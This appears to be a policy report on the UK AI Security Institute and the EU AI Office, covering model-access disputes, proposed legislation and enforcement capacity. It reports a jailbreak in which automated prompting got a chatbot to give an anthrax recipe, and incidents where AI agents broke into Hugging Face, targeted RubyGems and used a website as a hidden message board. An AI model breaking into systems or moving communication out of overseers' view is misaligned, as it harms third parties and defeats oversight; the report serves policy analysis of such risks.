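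In DSIT's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Hogarth added that security had been its focus from the start. Their account is mostly right, but the founding paper had listed effects on society, including biased answers and discrimination, as one of four priorities for testing. The institute has kept part of that priority. It still studies how AI influences human behaviour, and in 2025 it published a study showing that chatbots can change people's political opinions.

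Renaming the British institute changed its role less than renaming the American one did four months later. Kyle did not ask the testers to defend British companies against foreign regulation. The new name probably helped the institute politically by giving the Home Office and the intelligence agencies more reason to want it to continue.

### Two changes of prime minister

Sunak had made the institute a personal project, so his election defeat in July 2024 was the first real threat to it. Lewis had found that a change of governing party was risky for American agencies, but Starmer's Labour government kept the institute and later planned its budget up to 2030.

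Bradley attributes the institute's success to early political support, freedom to operate, money and talent, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Another reason is that the institute gives Britain early access to AI systems, which few other governments have. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy*, regard such access as useful for national security and economic growth, which a prime minister of any party can value. They also say that an industry of more than 12,500 people working on checks of AI systems has grown up around the institute. That probably gives the institute too much credit, since businesses that buy AI have their own reasons to want it checked.

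For a while the government seemed likely to move the institute further from ministers. In June 2025 the law firm Osborne Clarke wrote in its article on the spending review, *Government to invest over £2 billion in the UK's AI ecosystem* (2025), that the institute would become an arm's-length body, a public organisation that manages its own daily work. The next prime minister, Andy Burnham, also from Labour, moved it closer to ministers instead. Two days after he took office on July 20, 2026, his government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office (UK government, *Machinery of Government changes*). A further announcement placed it in the new Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet.

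The move worried some of the institute's supporters. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that such reorganisations take about 12 months, "an eternity in AI", and asked the government to make sure the institute would not lose momentum. Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports that the minister Ruth Anderson replied by confirming the institute's new home and noting that the AI minister would now attend cabinet. She did not address his concern about the transition. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Media UK that AI and cybersecurity policy would now be in different parts of government, although the institute and the National Cyber Security Centre have to work closely together.

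The institute's new home puts it closer to the prime minister, who can help it get money and attention. It also puts it beside a new AI Taskforce, which has a very different job from the 2023 one. The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* gives the new taskforce the job of spreading AI through public services and using it for economic growth, so a bad test result could now embarrass colleagues in the same office. The speed of the move also shows how little formal protection the institute has. A prime minister who can move it within days of taking office could probably close it almost as easily, though Burnham's government gave it more money three months later.

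### Dependence on the companies it tests

Much of the institute's expertise comes from developers. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. According to CEPA's article, whose author held a Google policy fellowship, hiring from the leading laboratories helped to build trust with the companies. But, as at the US centre, some testers may hope to work for a developer next. Even honest testers may worry about the same dangers and miss others if they trained in the same few laboratories.

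The institute also does research with the companies. It expanded its partnership with Google DeepMind in December 2025 and began one with the voice AI company ElevenLabs in February 2026. It runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as intended. The project had £27 million by February 2026, and its backers include Anthropic and OpenAI. These arrangements give researchers knowledge and money that they would struggle to get elsewhere. But the institute already relies on developers for access to their models, and the arrangements give it more to lose if it quarrels with one. Its loss of access in September 2026 showed that this risk is real.

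Ministers have their own reasons to stay on good terms with developers. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, his department also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. Another part of the department had negotiated the agreement, but Kyle was responsible for both it and the institute.

The largest company contribution so far goes to a different organisation, the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Treasury announced in October 2026. The lab will use AI to detect and track biological threats. The government is providing £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits for using their models. In *UK to build £300m AI ‘biosecurity lab’ to defend against future pandemics*, Paul adds the two together, but the lab cannot pay salaries or buy laboratory equipment with credits. If the companies value the credits at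 the price customers pay, as is usual, the credits also cost them less than their face value.

Free use of the best models could still be very valuable to the lab's scientists. But they may build their methods around two companies' products and then have to pay full price, or start again, when the credits run out. A sharper conflict could arise if the lab found that one of these models helped people to make a dangerous virus. Eastern Eye notes that the government has yet to give details of the lab's remit, so it is unclear whether the lab will judge its donors' models. The credits do not go to the institute, whose core budget is public money.

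The institute has some protection against conflicts of interest. Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining. The sale cost him a large gain, because the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and by May 2026 was heading for a value of perhaps $900 billion. The interviews and reports that the Civil Service Commission requires make it harder to appoint someone as a favour to a company. Under general civil service rules, staff who leave may also need permission to join a company they dealt with officially.

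The institute's record is also somewhat reassuring. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its staff broke through the safeguards on a new ChatGPT model in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads that team, describes a practical relationship in which the institute reports the problems it finds and the company tries to fix them. The institute also publishes its testing software, Inspect, so outsiders can run many of the same kinds of tests.

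But the institute shares much of its research only with certain companies and government agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether it treats all developers equally. It is also unclear how much the companies reveal in return. The institute's website mentions "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained.

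## The UK institute: access to models without legal powers

The UK institute must ask developers for access to each unreleased model it tests, and no British law requires them to agree. Most developers agreed in the summer of 2026. In August the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. Within a month of his statement, Anthropic launched a model that the institute had not seen.

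### How voluntary access works

The developer sets the terms each time it gives testers access to a model, and the version it provides affects what they can learn. If testers get the version customers will use, they can find out how well its safeguards hold. If the developer removes the safeguards, they can also measure what the model could do for someone who got around them.

The New York Times report in The Indian Express describes a test in which a chatbot refused to list the ingredients of an anthrax weapon, so four experts used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts. It eventually gave them a recipe. After learning of such a result, the developer decides what to fix and when to release the model.

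The institute publishes its research, but the public does not always learn which model a result is about. The newspaper agreed for safety reasons not to name the chatbot in the anthrax test. But in April 2026, the institute released its findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model.

Ministers are also reluctant to say which companies cooperate. In January 2026 an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute the same early access to their models as Google DeepMind had given it to Gemini 3. Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary on models being tested". This discretion probably makes developers more willing to take part, but it also lets a company refuse without Parliament finding out.

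At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. Some companies seem to have refused, since by the following year the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for these tests, according to Rowe in *MPs on AI*. The Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused. Publicity was about the only penalty available, because the agreement was not legally binding and nobody had broken a law.

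### The access dispute of September and October 2026

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. It had let American testing bodies, but not the UK institute, examine the model beforehand. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

Henry de Zoete, by then the institute's director, confirmed this in a letter that month to Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee. He wrote that Anthropic had "made clear" that no organisation outside the United States had the model. He also pointed out that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Anthropic's reason is less certain. British officials told the Financial Times that they saw a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, but Anthropic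 gave no explanation, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard.

Parliament did not get a full account at first. On September 7, Narayan told MPs in writing that the institute worked with developers before they released their models, but he did not mention Mythos 5.1 (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The same day, Byrne complained to de Zoete that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away (Byrne, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026).

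The dispute widened after September 22, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Politico, citing a senior US official and another person, both anonymous, reported that the office of the US national cyber director had asked both companies not to share their new models with the institute until American authorities had tested them. An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. OpenAI declined to comment. The report is fairly credible because people in both governments described the request, but the exact terms are unknown.

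According to Mint, the US official said that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". The institute's early access to GPT-6 Astra seems inconsistent with that policy, unless American testers had finished with Astra first. The policy might also explain why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, though the company did not say so. Outsiders can't check this because the White House keeps its framework for reviewing models secret.

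The request was reportedly for a delay, not a permanent ban. The institute could still test the models once they were on public sale, but only with their safeguards on and too late to affect the release. The timing was embarrassing for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who spent that week at the United Nations promoting the institute as a leader in international AI safety.

On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give the institute early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, adds that representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions.

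Narayan spoke publicly the next day. The Indian Express quotes the minister as confirming that the institute was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". Gemini is a Google model, but the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models, so his statement does not show whether the institute had received the ones in dispute.

Ministers have never confirmed that the institute lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1. In his speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said the government had worked with Washington and the developers "to retain access". Some press coverage went further than the evidence. For example, Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* states as fact that the Trump administration had blocked access for all testing bodies outside the United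 States.

Narayan said he was very confident that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

### The statute that ministers promised

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The new government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for new laws (Rough, 2026, *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs).

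In January 2025 the government also promised, in a reply to the Commons science committee, to put the institute on a statutory footing and to consult shortly on binding rules for developers. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), the statutory footing was meant to strengthen the institute's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers. Parliament would therefore have given the institute a legal existence, but not necessarily a right to demand access to models.

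The government has introduced neither law. Ministers continued to say that they might legislate but gave no date. In February 2026 the government told the Lords that it would legislate "where necessary" but carefully, to avoid stifling innovation (Westminster Brief, 2026). In April an MP asked about compulsory independent safety assessments, and Narayan answered that regulators should deal with the vast majority of AI systems at the point of use. That approach works for a medical tool or a recruitment program, but less well for a frontier model whose dangerous capabilities are the same whoever uses it.

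In his October speech, Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, responded that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" (ITPro, *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*).

The Crime and Policing Act 2026 already lets ministers make regulations on AI safety, particularly on illegal AI-generated content, but Rough found in October that they had not used this power. They also plan to add measures on AI incidents to a cybersecurity bill before the Lords.

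Members of both houses of Parliament have tried to move faster than the government. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed amending the cybersecurity bill to let the state order an emergency shutdown of a malfunctioning model, but the government rejected the amendment. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Bills from individual members rarely become law, and this one is unlikely to get far without government support, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

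### What a British law could have changed

The statutory footing promised in 2025 would have made the institute harder to abolish. It would probably have made no difference in September 2026, because developers would still have decided what to share.

A stronger law could make testing by the institute a condition of selling a frontier model in Britain. Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, similarly argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* proposes to enforce by law the testing that companies have already promised, partly because this would give Britain more leverage abroad. That leverage would come from companies wanting to keep their British customers. The EU's legal power to demand access also depends on companies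 wanting to keep their customers there, but its market is much larger.

If such a law applied only to models on sale in Britain, it would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could have covered Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models. OpenAI and Anthropic would then have had to ignore the White House's request, postpone their British launches or skip Britain. Postponement seems most likely, because the White House reportedly asked only that American testers go first. British customers might have waited a few weeks, but the institute would have tested the models before they went on sale in Britain.

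The law would be much less effective against a formal American order. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. If it barred a company from sharing a model with British testers, the company would almost certainly obey its own government and keep the model out of Britain. Google DeepMind is more exposed to British law than the others because it is based in London, but its parent company is American.

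When it rejected the shutdown power, the British government also argued that blocking models in Britain would not stop others from developing or misusing them elsewhere (LBC, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’*, 2026). This is true, but it is a better argument against a shutdown power than against compulsory testing. Testing can be useful even if development continues abroad, because the institute's findings help British hospitals and banks prepare for a model that criminals will soon have.

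Parliament could at least require the institute's director to tell a committee whenever a developer refuses access, or to publish a list of tested models each year. Neither duty would force an American company to give access to a model, but refusing would hurt its reputation, and MPs would not have to rely on leaks.

### Two parliamentary reports

The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, published its report in September 2026, during the access dispute. The report started from people's rights, such as privacy and the ability to challenge a computer's decision. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* summarises the main proposal as a single, independent oversight body, established by statute, that could set codes of practice and impose sanctions. The committee would also ban some uses of AI, including subliminal techniques, and place heavier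 duties on higher-risk systems.

The committee pointed out that developers deal with the institute voluntarily, and that British regulators cannot test a system before its release or block it. But the body the committee proposed would do much more than the institute does. For example, it would work on human rights problems such as bias and discrimination, which the institute stopped working on in 2025.

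*Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on November 18 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, is closer to the institute's own work. The committee, seven of whose eleven members belong to the governing Labour Party, presents regulation as good for the economy. It calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, but only if people trust AI enough to use it. That figure comes from the top of a wide range of estimates by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, so it is closer to a best case than a forecast.

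The committee calls the institute's work "invaluable", but says that as long as companies cooperate by choice, nobody can be sure that the institute will see a new model before its launch or that developers will reveal their incidents. Nor is there any guarantee that a company will act if the government thinks its model is unsafe and the company disagrees. Even if every developer gave the institute access to every model on time, a company could still release a model in which the institute had found a serious danger.

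According to SCL, developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models. But it also heard that companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they meet them. Former employees described commercial pressure and contracts that discourage staff from raising concerns. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session to close ten gaps.

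| Gap | What the committee wants |
|---|---|
| No definition of unacceptable harms and risks | Ministers set the limits, using the institute's evidence |
| No legal power to obtain models | Developers of designated high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access |
| No independent check on safety claims | A regulator can require one |
| Weak controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing |
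| No compulsory safety evidence before release | Developers must support their safety claims and reassess a system after major changes |
| No compulsory incident reporting | Developers must report incidents, and near misses too |
| No power to stop a dangerous model | The regulator can delay or ban a release, or suspend a service |
| Few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, with international cooperation on high-risk releases |
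| Unclear liability | Clear responsibility along the supply chain and ways for people to obtain redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for reporting concerns |

The committee accepts that most leading models come from American and Chinese companies outside Britain's jurisdiction, so it also wants an international convention on AI safety. It insists, however, that ministers should act at home without waiting for one.

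### Should the tester also be the regulator?

The business committee wants the new regulator to be separate from the institute. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, the institute would supply technical evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules.

There are good reasons to separate testing from regulation. Developers may be more open with testers who can't fine them. The institute also runs a research project that OpenAI and Anthropic help to fund, which is already a little awkward for a tester and would be much worse for a regulator. And an office that both tests a model and approves its release would have a reason to defend its approval if the model later caused harm.

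The campaign group ControlAI takes the opposite view and wants to make the institute itself the regulator, with authority to enforce safety standards. Britain would then not need to recruit a second group of experts, which would be difficult when even the institute struggles to match private pay. The people who found a dangerous flaw could act on it without first having to persuade another office.

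Keeping the institute separate from the regulator may also do less to keep developers open than its supporters hope. If the regulator can use the institute's results to stop a release, a developer has almost as much reason to be guarded with the institute as with the regulator. The American bill H.R. 9363 would address this by barring governments from using test information to regulate a company's related activities, but then a worrying result might lead to no action. The business committee proposes making access compulsory. That would get the institute a model, but a law cannot easily make a company's engineers explain the model's odd behaviour or answer a question on the same day.

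Others doubt that Britain needs a new AI regulator, or needs one yet. Harper (2026), a Conservative peer and former minister, told the Lords that existing regulators should apply common principles to AI in their own fields. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* accepts that frontier AI may eventually need its own regulator, but notes a debate over whether to create one while safety standards are immature. One option it mentions is to give ministers interim powers.

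### The case for staying voluntary

The institute has obtained a great deal of access to models without legal powers. In June 2026 a government minister told the Lords that it was one of a handful of organisations to have had both Mythos and Fable before their release. De Zoete credits "trusted relationships" for such access. Cooperation is also quicker than legislation. Labour promised binding rules in 2024 and had not introduced them more than two years later. In that time the institute tested several generations of models.

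In early December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, gave the government's most direct answer to calls for a law. The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, had just suggested that developers must allow independent testing of their models. Asked whether the government could force them to, Reynolds said that a legal step could lead Britain to lose access to frontier models, which would be "counterproductive". Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* reports that he also said having rules but "no one to regulate" was as bad as having all the companies and no rules.

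His warning is plausible for a model like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic could easily keep in the United States. It is less convincing for products sold to millions of people, because a company that withdrew one from Britain to avoid a test would lose customers. Some developers may not object to a law. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reports that OpenAI now supports mandatory safety requirements and independent assessments for frontier companies, and notes that rich companies can afford such rules more easily than smaller competitors.

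The September dispute is awkward for Reynolds because the institute did not get Mythos 5.1 even though Britain had no compulsory testing law. He could reply that ministers restored good terms within weeks by talking to Washington and the companies, and that a legal fight might have taken longer. But ministers would have to negotiate successfully again each time the White House changed its mind. Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* reports that a committee of MPs had already warned, after the American restrictions in June, of the risk of relying on allies for such technology.

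Burnham prefers to seek an international agreement. He proposed four safeguards to MPs shortly before Reynolds spoke, including that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks. For now he has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* reports that he hopes leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, will agree to the safeguards in Manchester on November 27 and 28, 2027. The United States belongs to the G20, and President Trump has called worldwide AI regulation a "globalist scheme".

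## The EU AI Office: strong powers and few staff

The European Union already has most of the powers that Britain's business committee wants. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers, test their models, order changes and seek fines. But fewer than 40 people work in the unit that examines the most capable models. The office is also part of the European Commission, which has to negotiate over tariffs with the United States, where most leading developers are based.

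### An office inside the Commission

The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, set up the AI Office in January 2024 by its own decision, inside its department for digital policy. The AI Act, which the EU adopted later that year, gives the office many duties but defines it as a function of the Commission. The office has no legal personality, so it cannot sign a contract or appear in court in its own name, and any demand it makes for a document is legally the Commission's.

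The task is set by law, so the European Parliament and the member states would have to amend the Act to remove it. The office itself is less secure, because the Commission could rename it, split it up or move its staff by an internal decision, as long as somebody in the Commission still did the work.

The Commission funds the office's staff posts from its part of the EU budget, which the Parliament and the member states set every year. The office receives no income from the companies it supervises. *The case for a European Union digital enforcement authority* (2026), a policy brief from the think tank Bruegel, contrasts this with the Digital Services Act, under which the largest online platforms pay a yearly fee of up to 0.05 per cent of their worldwide net income.

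The staff also work under politicians, including the commissioner responsible for them, Henna Virkkunen, who is the vice-president for technology. EU law requires national data protection authorities to be independent, but *Closing the EU Enforcement Gap* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) points out that no equivalent rule covers the Commission's enforcement work. A commissioner or the president can therefore slow a case for reasons that have nothing to do with AI.

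### Which models the rules cover

The office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. These models can do many different tasks, and other companies build them into their products. Developers of these models must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content they used for training.

Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate other models. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply even if developers let people download the model, as the Arabic news site Arab48 explains.

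The duties began in August 2025, a year before the office could enforce them. Models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### From a request to a fine

The office's first tool is a request for information under Article 91. According to Mondaq, the request must state its purpose and legal basis, set a deadline and warn the company about possible fines. It is unclear whether a company can be fined for ignoring a first request. Mondaq's account suggests that it can, while Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that a fine is possible only after a second request. The first letters were titled "Simple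 request for information", which fits Euractiv's version better.

Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission can request access through the interface that business customers use or by other technical means, and it can ask for source code. The British institute lacks this power. But the Act does not require developers to get the office's approval before releasing a model, so an evaluation may well come after the release.

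Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to comply with the rules, and to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about it. In the most serious cases, it can restrict a model's sale in the EU, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make the company's promises in that dialogue legally binding. A small office will probably prefer this route because a negotiated promise takes less work than a contested order.

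Fines come last, under Article 101. The maximum is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage matters for any company with a turnover above €500 million. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a company for breaking the rules intentionally or through negligence, giving misleading information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a corrective measure. The company can appeal to the EU's courts. (The ceiling of 7 per cent that appears in some press reports is for banned uses of AI.)

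The office has further powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. According to Mondaq, the office can inspect the company's premises and interview people there.

### How many people do this work

The office had 145 staff in six teams at the end of July 2026, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The AI safety team had 38 people and the regulation and compliance team had 34. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 for the evaluation unit, which is probably the AI safety team at a slightly different date. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a French non-profit, told Soares that about 35 people work on enforcement, which could refer to either team. If both teams work on enforcement, the total is 72, about half the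 office.

*EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express, gives the total as about 125 by October. Some people may have left, or the two counts may treat temporary staff differently.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes the expansion as already happening, but Soares reports that the posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget.

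Supervising the most capable models would probably take more than 150 people, according to Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish article that also uses SaferAI's figure of 35. Zenner and Koomen reach a similar number by using the staffing ratio of the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority, which will have about ten employees for each financial group it supervises directly. Applied to the 10 to 14 companies they expect to fall under the rules for general-purpose models, this ratio gives a team of up to 140, which would also enforce some data protection law.

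That ratio is probably too generous. Bruegel notes that only half of the authority's staff will supervise companies directly, which lowers the ratio to about five to one and the team to 50 to 70 people. If all 38 new posts went to the evaluation unit, it would have 74 people, slightly above that range. But people who evaluate AI models often have to invent the test first, while the methods for checking a bank's controls are fairly settled.

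### Pay, contracts and outside testers

Dagens PS blames the slow hiring largely on EU pay scales. The EU pays its staff by grade, so the office cannot offer a machine-learning engineer more than the grade allows. EU employees pay an EU tax instead of national income tax, which makes the salaries better than they look, but this hardly closes the gap with a developer's pay.

Permanent EU officials normally have to pass a competition that can take a year or more. To hire faster, the office has recruited technical specialists as contract agents, who can stay at the Commission for up to six years. That is long enough to become good at the job, but the office regularly has to replace its most experienced specialists. Applicants usually need EU citizenship, which excludes many people who learned to test models in San Francisco or London.

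The office can also buy expertise. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for six technical assistance contracts worth about €9 million in total. Five covered specific risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and the sixth covered software for testing AI agents. Contractors can pay market salaries and may already have the right tests, but many organisations with this expertise also work for AI developers. Zenner and Koomen want outside advisers to disclose their commercial ties in a register and to wait before advising on matters that affect a former client.

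With so few people, the office has to choose its targets carefully. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, warns it against devoting all its effort to cyberattacks and loss of control just because those risks are in the headlines. The office could follow both pieces of advice by examining a handful of companies for many different risks, but each additional risk needs its own specialists.

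### Advisers and people who report problems

A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office. The panel has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times. It can send the office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a risk across the EU, and the office can respond by evaluating the model. The experts have other jobs, so they cannot replace full-time testers. Their alerts may add more to the office's independence than to its testing capacity, because a commissioner who didn't want a model investigated would have to explain why the office had ignored a formal warning from its own scientific panel.

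The office has also appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser to support testing and evaluation.

Three channels bring in information from outside:

- a complaints tool for alleged breaches of the Act
- a confidential tool for whistleblowers
- a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model, which have a legal right to complain to the office about the developer

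The whistleblower tool is probably the most useful of these for frontier models, because usually only employees know when a company has skipped a test or ignored its result.

### The first requests

The office first used its powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent letters requesting information. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers before the office, dates the letters August 24 (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), and Euractiv reported on them two days later. Mondaq gives the date as August 29, which may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend.

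One set of questions went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. The other set concerned safety and security. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' advice, and how they monitor models after release.

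The Commission did not name the recipients, though Arab48 reports that they included Chinese companies. Virkkunen said that some developers of the most advanced models had received questions, while others had not because the office was already in close contact with them.

The names of two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, became public in October, according to AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both companies' models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests that summer. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*, which relies on a Euronews report, says the Commission thought the companies had not volunteered enough information about these incidents. The requests for information were a preliminary step to a possible investigation, though some headlines called them an investigation. By mid-October the Commission had not found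 a breach or imposed a fine.

The companies may have a good legal defence. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers these incidents at all (Constantin 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain that the rules leave out the testing phase. The Commission replies that it can act from the testing phase onwards if a developer loses control of a model in a way that affects the EU's market.

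The Commission's argument is strongest for a model that is already on sale, because its developer has continuing duties to control the risks. Two OpenAI models were involved in the July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had begun to release in June, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. The other was unreleased. If the courts reject the Commission's argument for unreleased models, the office will have little power over a developer's most capable models while the developer is still testing them.

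### What the office learns, and from whom

The Commission has a legal right to incident reports, and it denies that it first learned of the Hugging Face break-in from the company's blog. Its spokesman confirmed on July 23 that OpenAI had notified it, and on July 31 officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public (The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Outsiders have only the officials' word for the timing. The Commission also said little in public about the break-in, and an association of small technology companies described Europe's response as "silence".

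The complaint is fairer for a later case. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that the company had filed no formal incident report and had also not reported a case in which its agents used a German-language website as a message board. OpenAI said its agents had used RubyGems for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the researchers' claim about attempts to exploit flaws.

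OpenAI may not have broken the law. The Act requires reports of "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A developer can therefore decide that an incident falls below the threshold, and the office may never hear about it. A duty to report near misses, which the British committee wants, would reduce this problem.

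The EU has also had difficulty getting access to models. Anthropic let the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, examine its Mythos model, but in late July the Commission was still negotiating its own test. According to EFE, the Commission wanted to avoid endangering essential infrastructure or revealing sensitive information to the company. AFP reports that the EU needed months to test Mythos after the American export controls of June, and an unnamed EU official admitted that the problem could return. The Commission is now building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

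The right to demand access should shorten such negotiations. But it would be of little use against a formal American export ban, as would a British testing law.

### Pressure from Washington

In July 2026, shortly before the office got its new powers, the Commission announced that it would fine Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms. President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, fears that the US administration will see enforcement of the AI Act as another attack on American business.

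The Commission has given way to such pressure before. In 2021 it suspended work on a digital tax after American threats. *Europe’s Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that in early 2026 the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, personally ordered the delay of a fine over Google's search engine that her competition department had already prepared. The July fine shows that threats don't always work. But an EU official told AFP that the bloc might hesitate to use its full powers against American AI companies, because Europe depends on their technology.

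In *Making Enforcement Negotiable*, Küsters tried to measure how this pressure affected enforcement of the Digital Markets Act. He found that after Trump took office in January 2025, the Commission's overall activity under the law rose by 18 per cent, while formal enforcement decisions fell by 37 per cent. This is consistent with the Commission avoiding confrontation. The evidence is weak, though, because the law was new and the number of formal decisions depends heavily on when a few large cases end.

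Pressure can also lead to overly harsh penalties. Bruegel warns that the Commission might impose them on foreign companies in the hope of helping European ones. Virkkunen's responsibilities include "tech sovereignty", the policy of making Europe less dependent on foreign technology, so an American developer could suspect this motive even when a penalty was deserved.

### Should enforcement move to a separate agency?

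Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, and Koomen, an independent analyst, propose a Digital Enforcement Agency. Their main objection is that the Commission now writes digital laws, enforces them and evaluates its own work while also bargaining with foreign governments.

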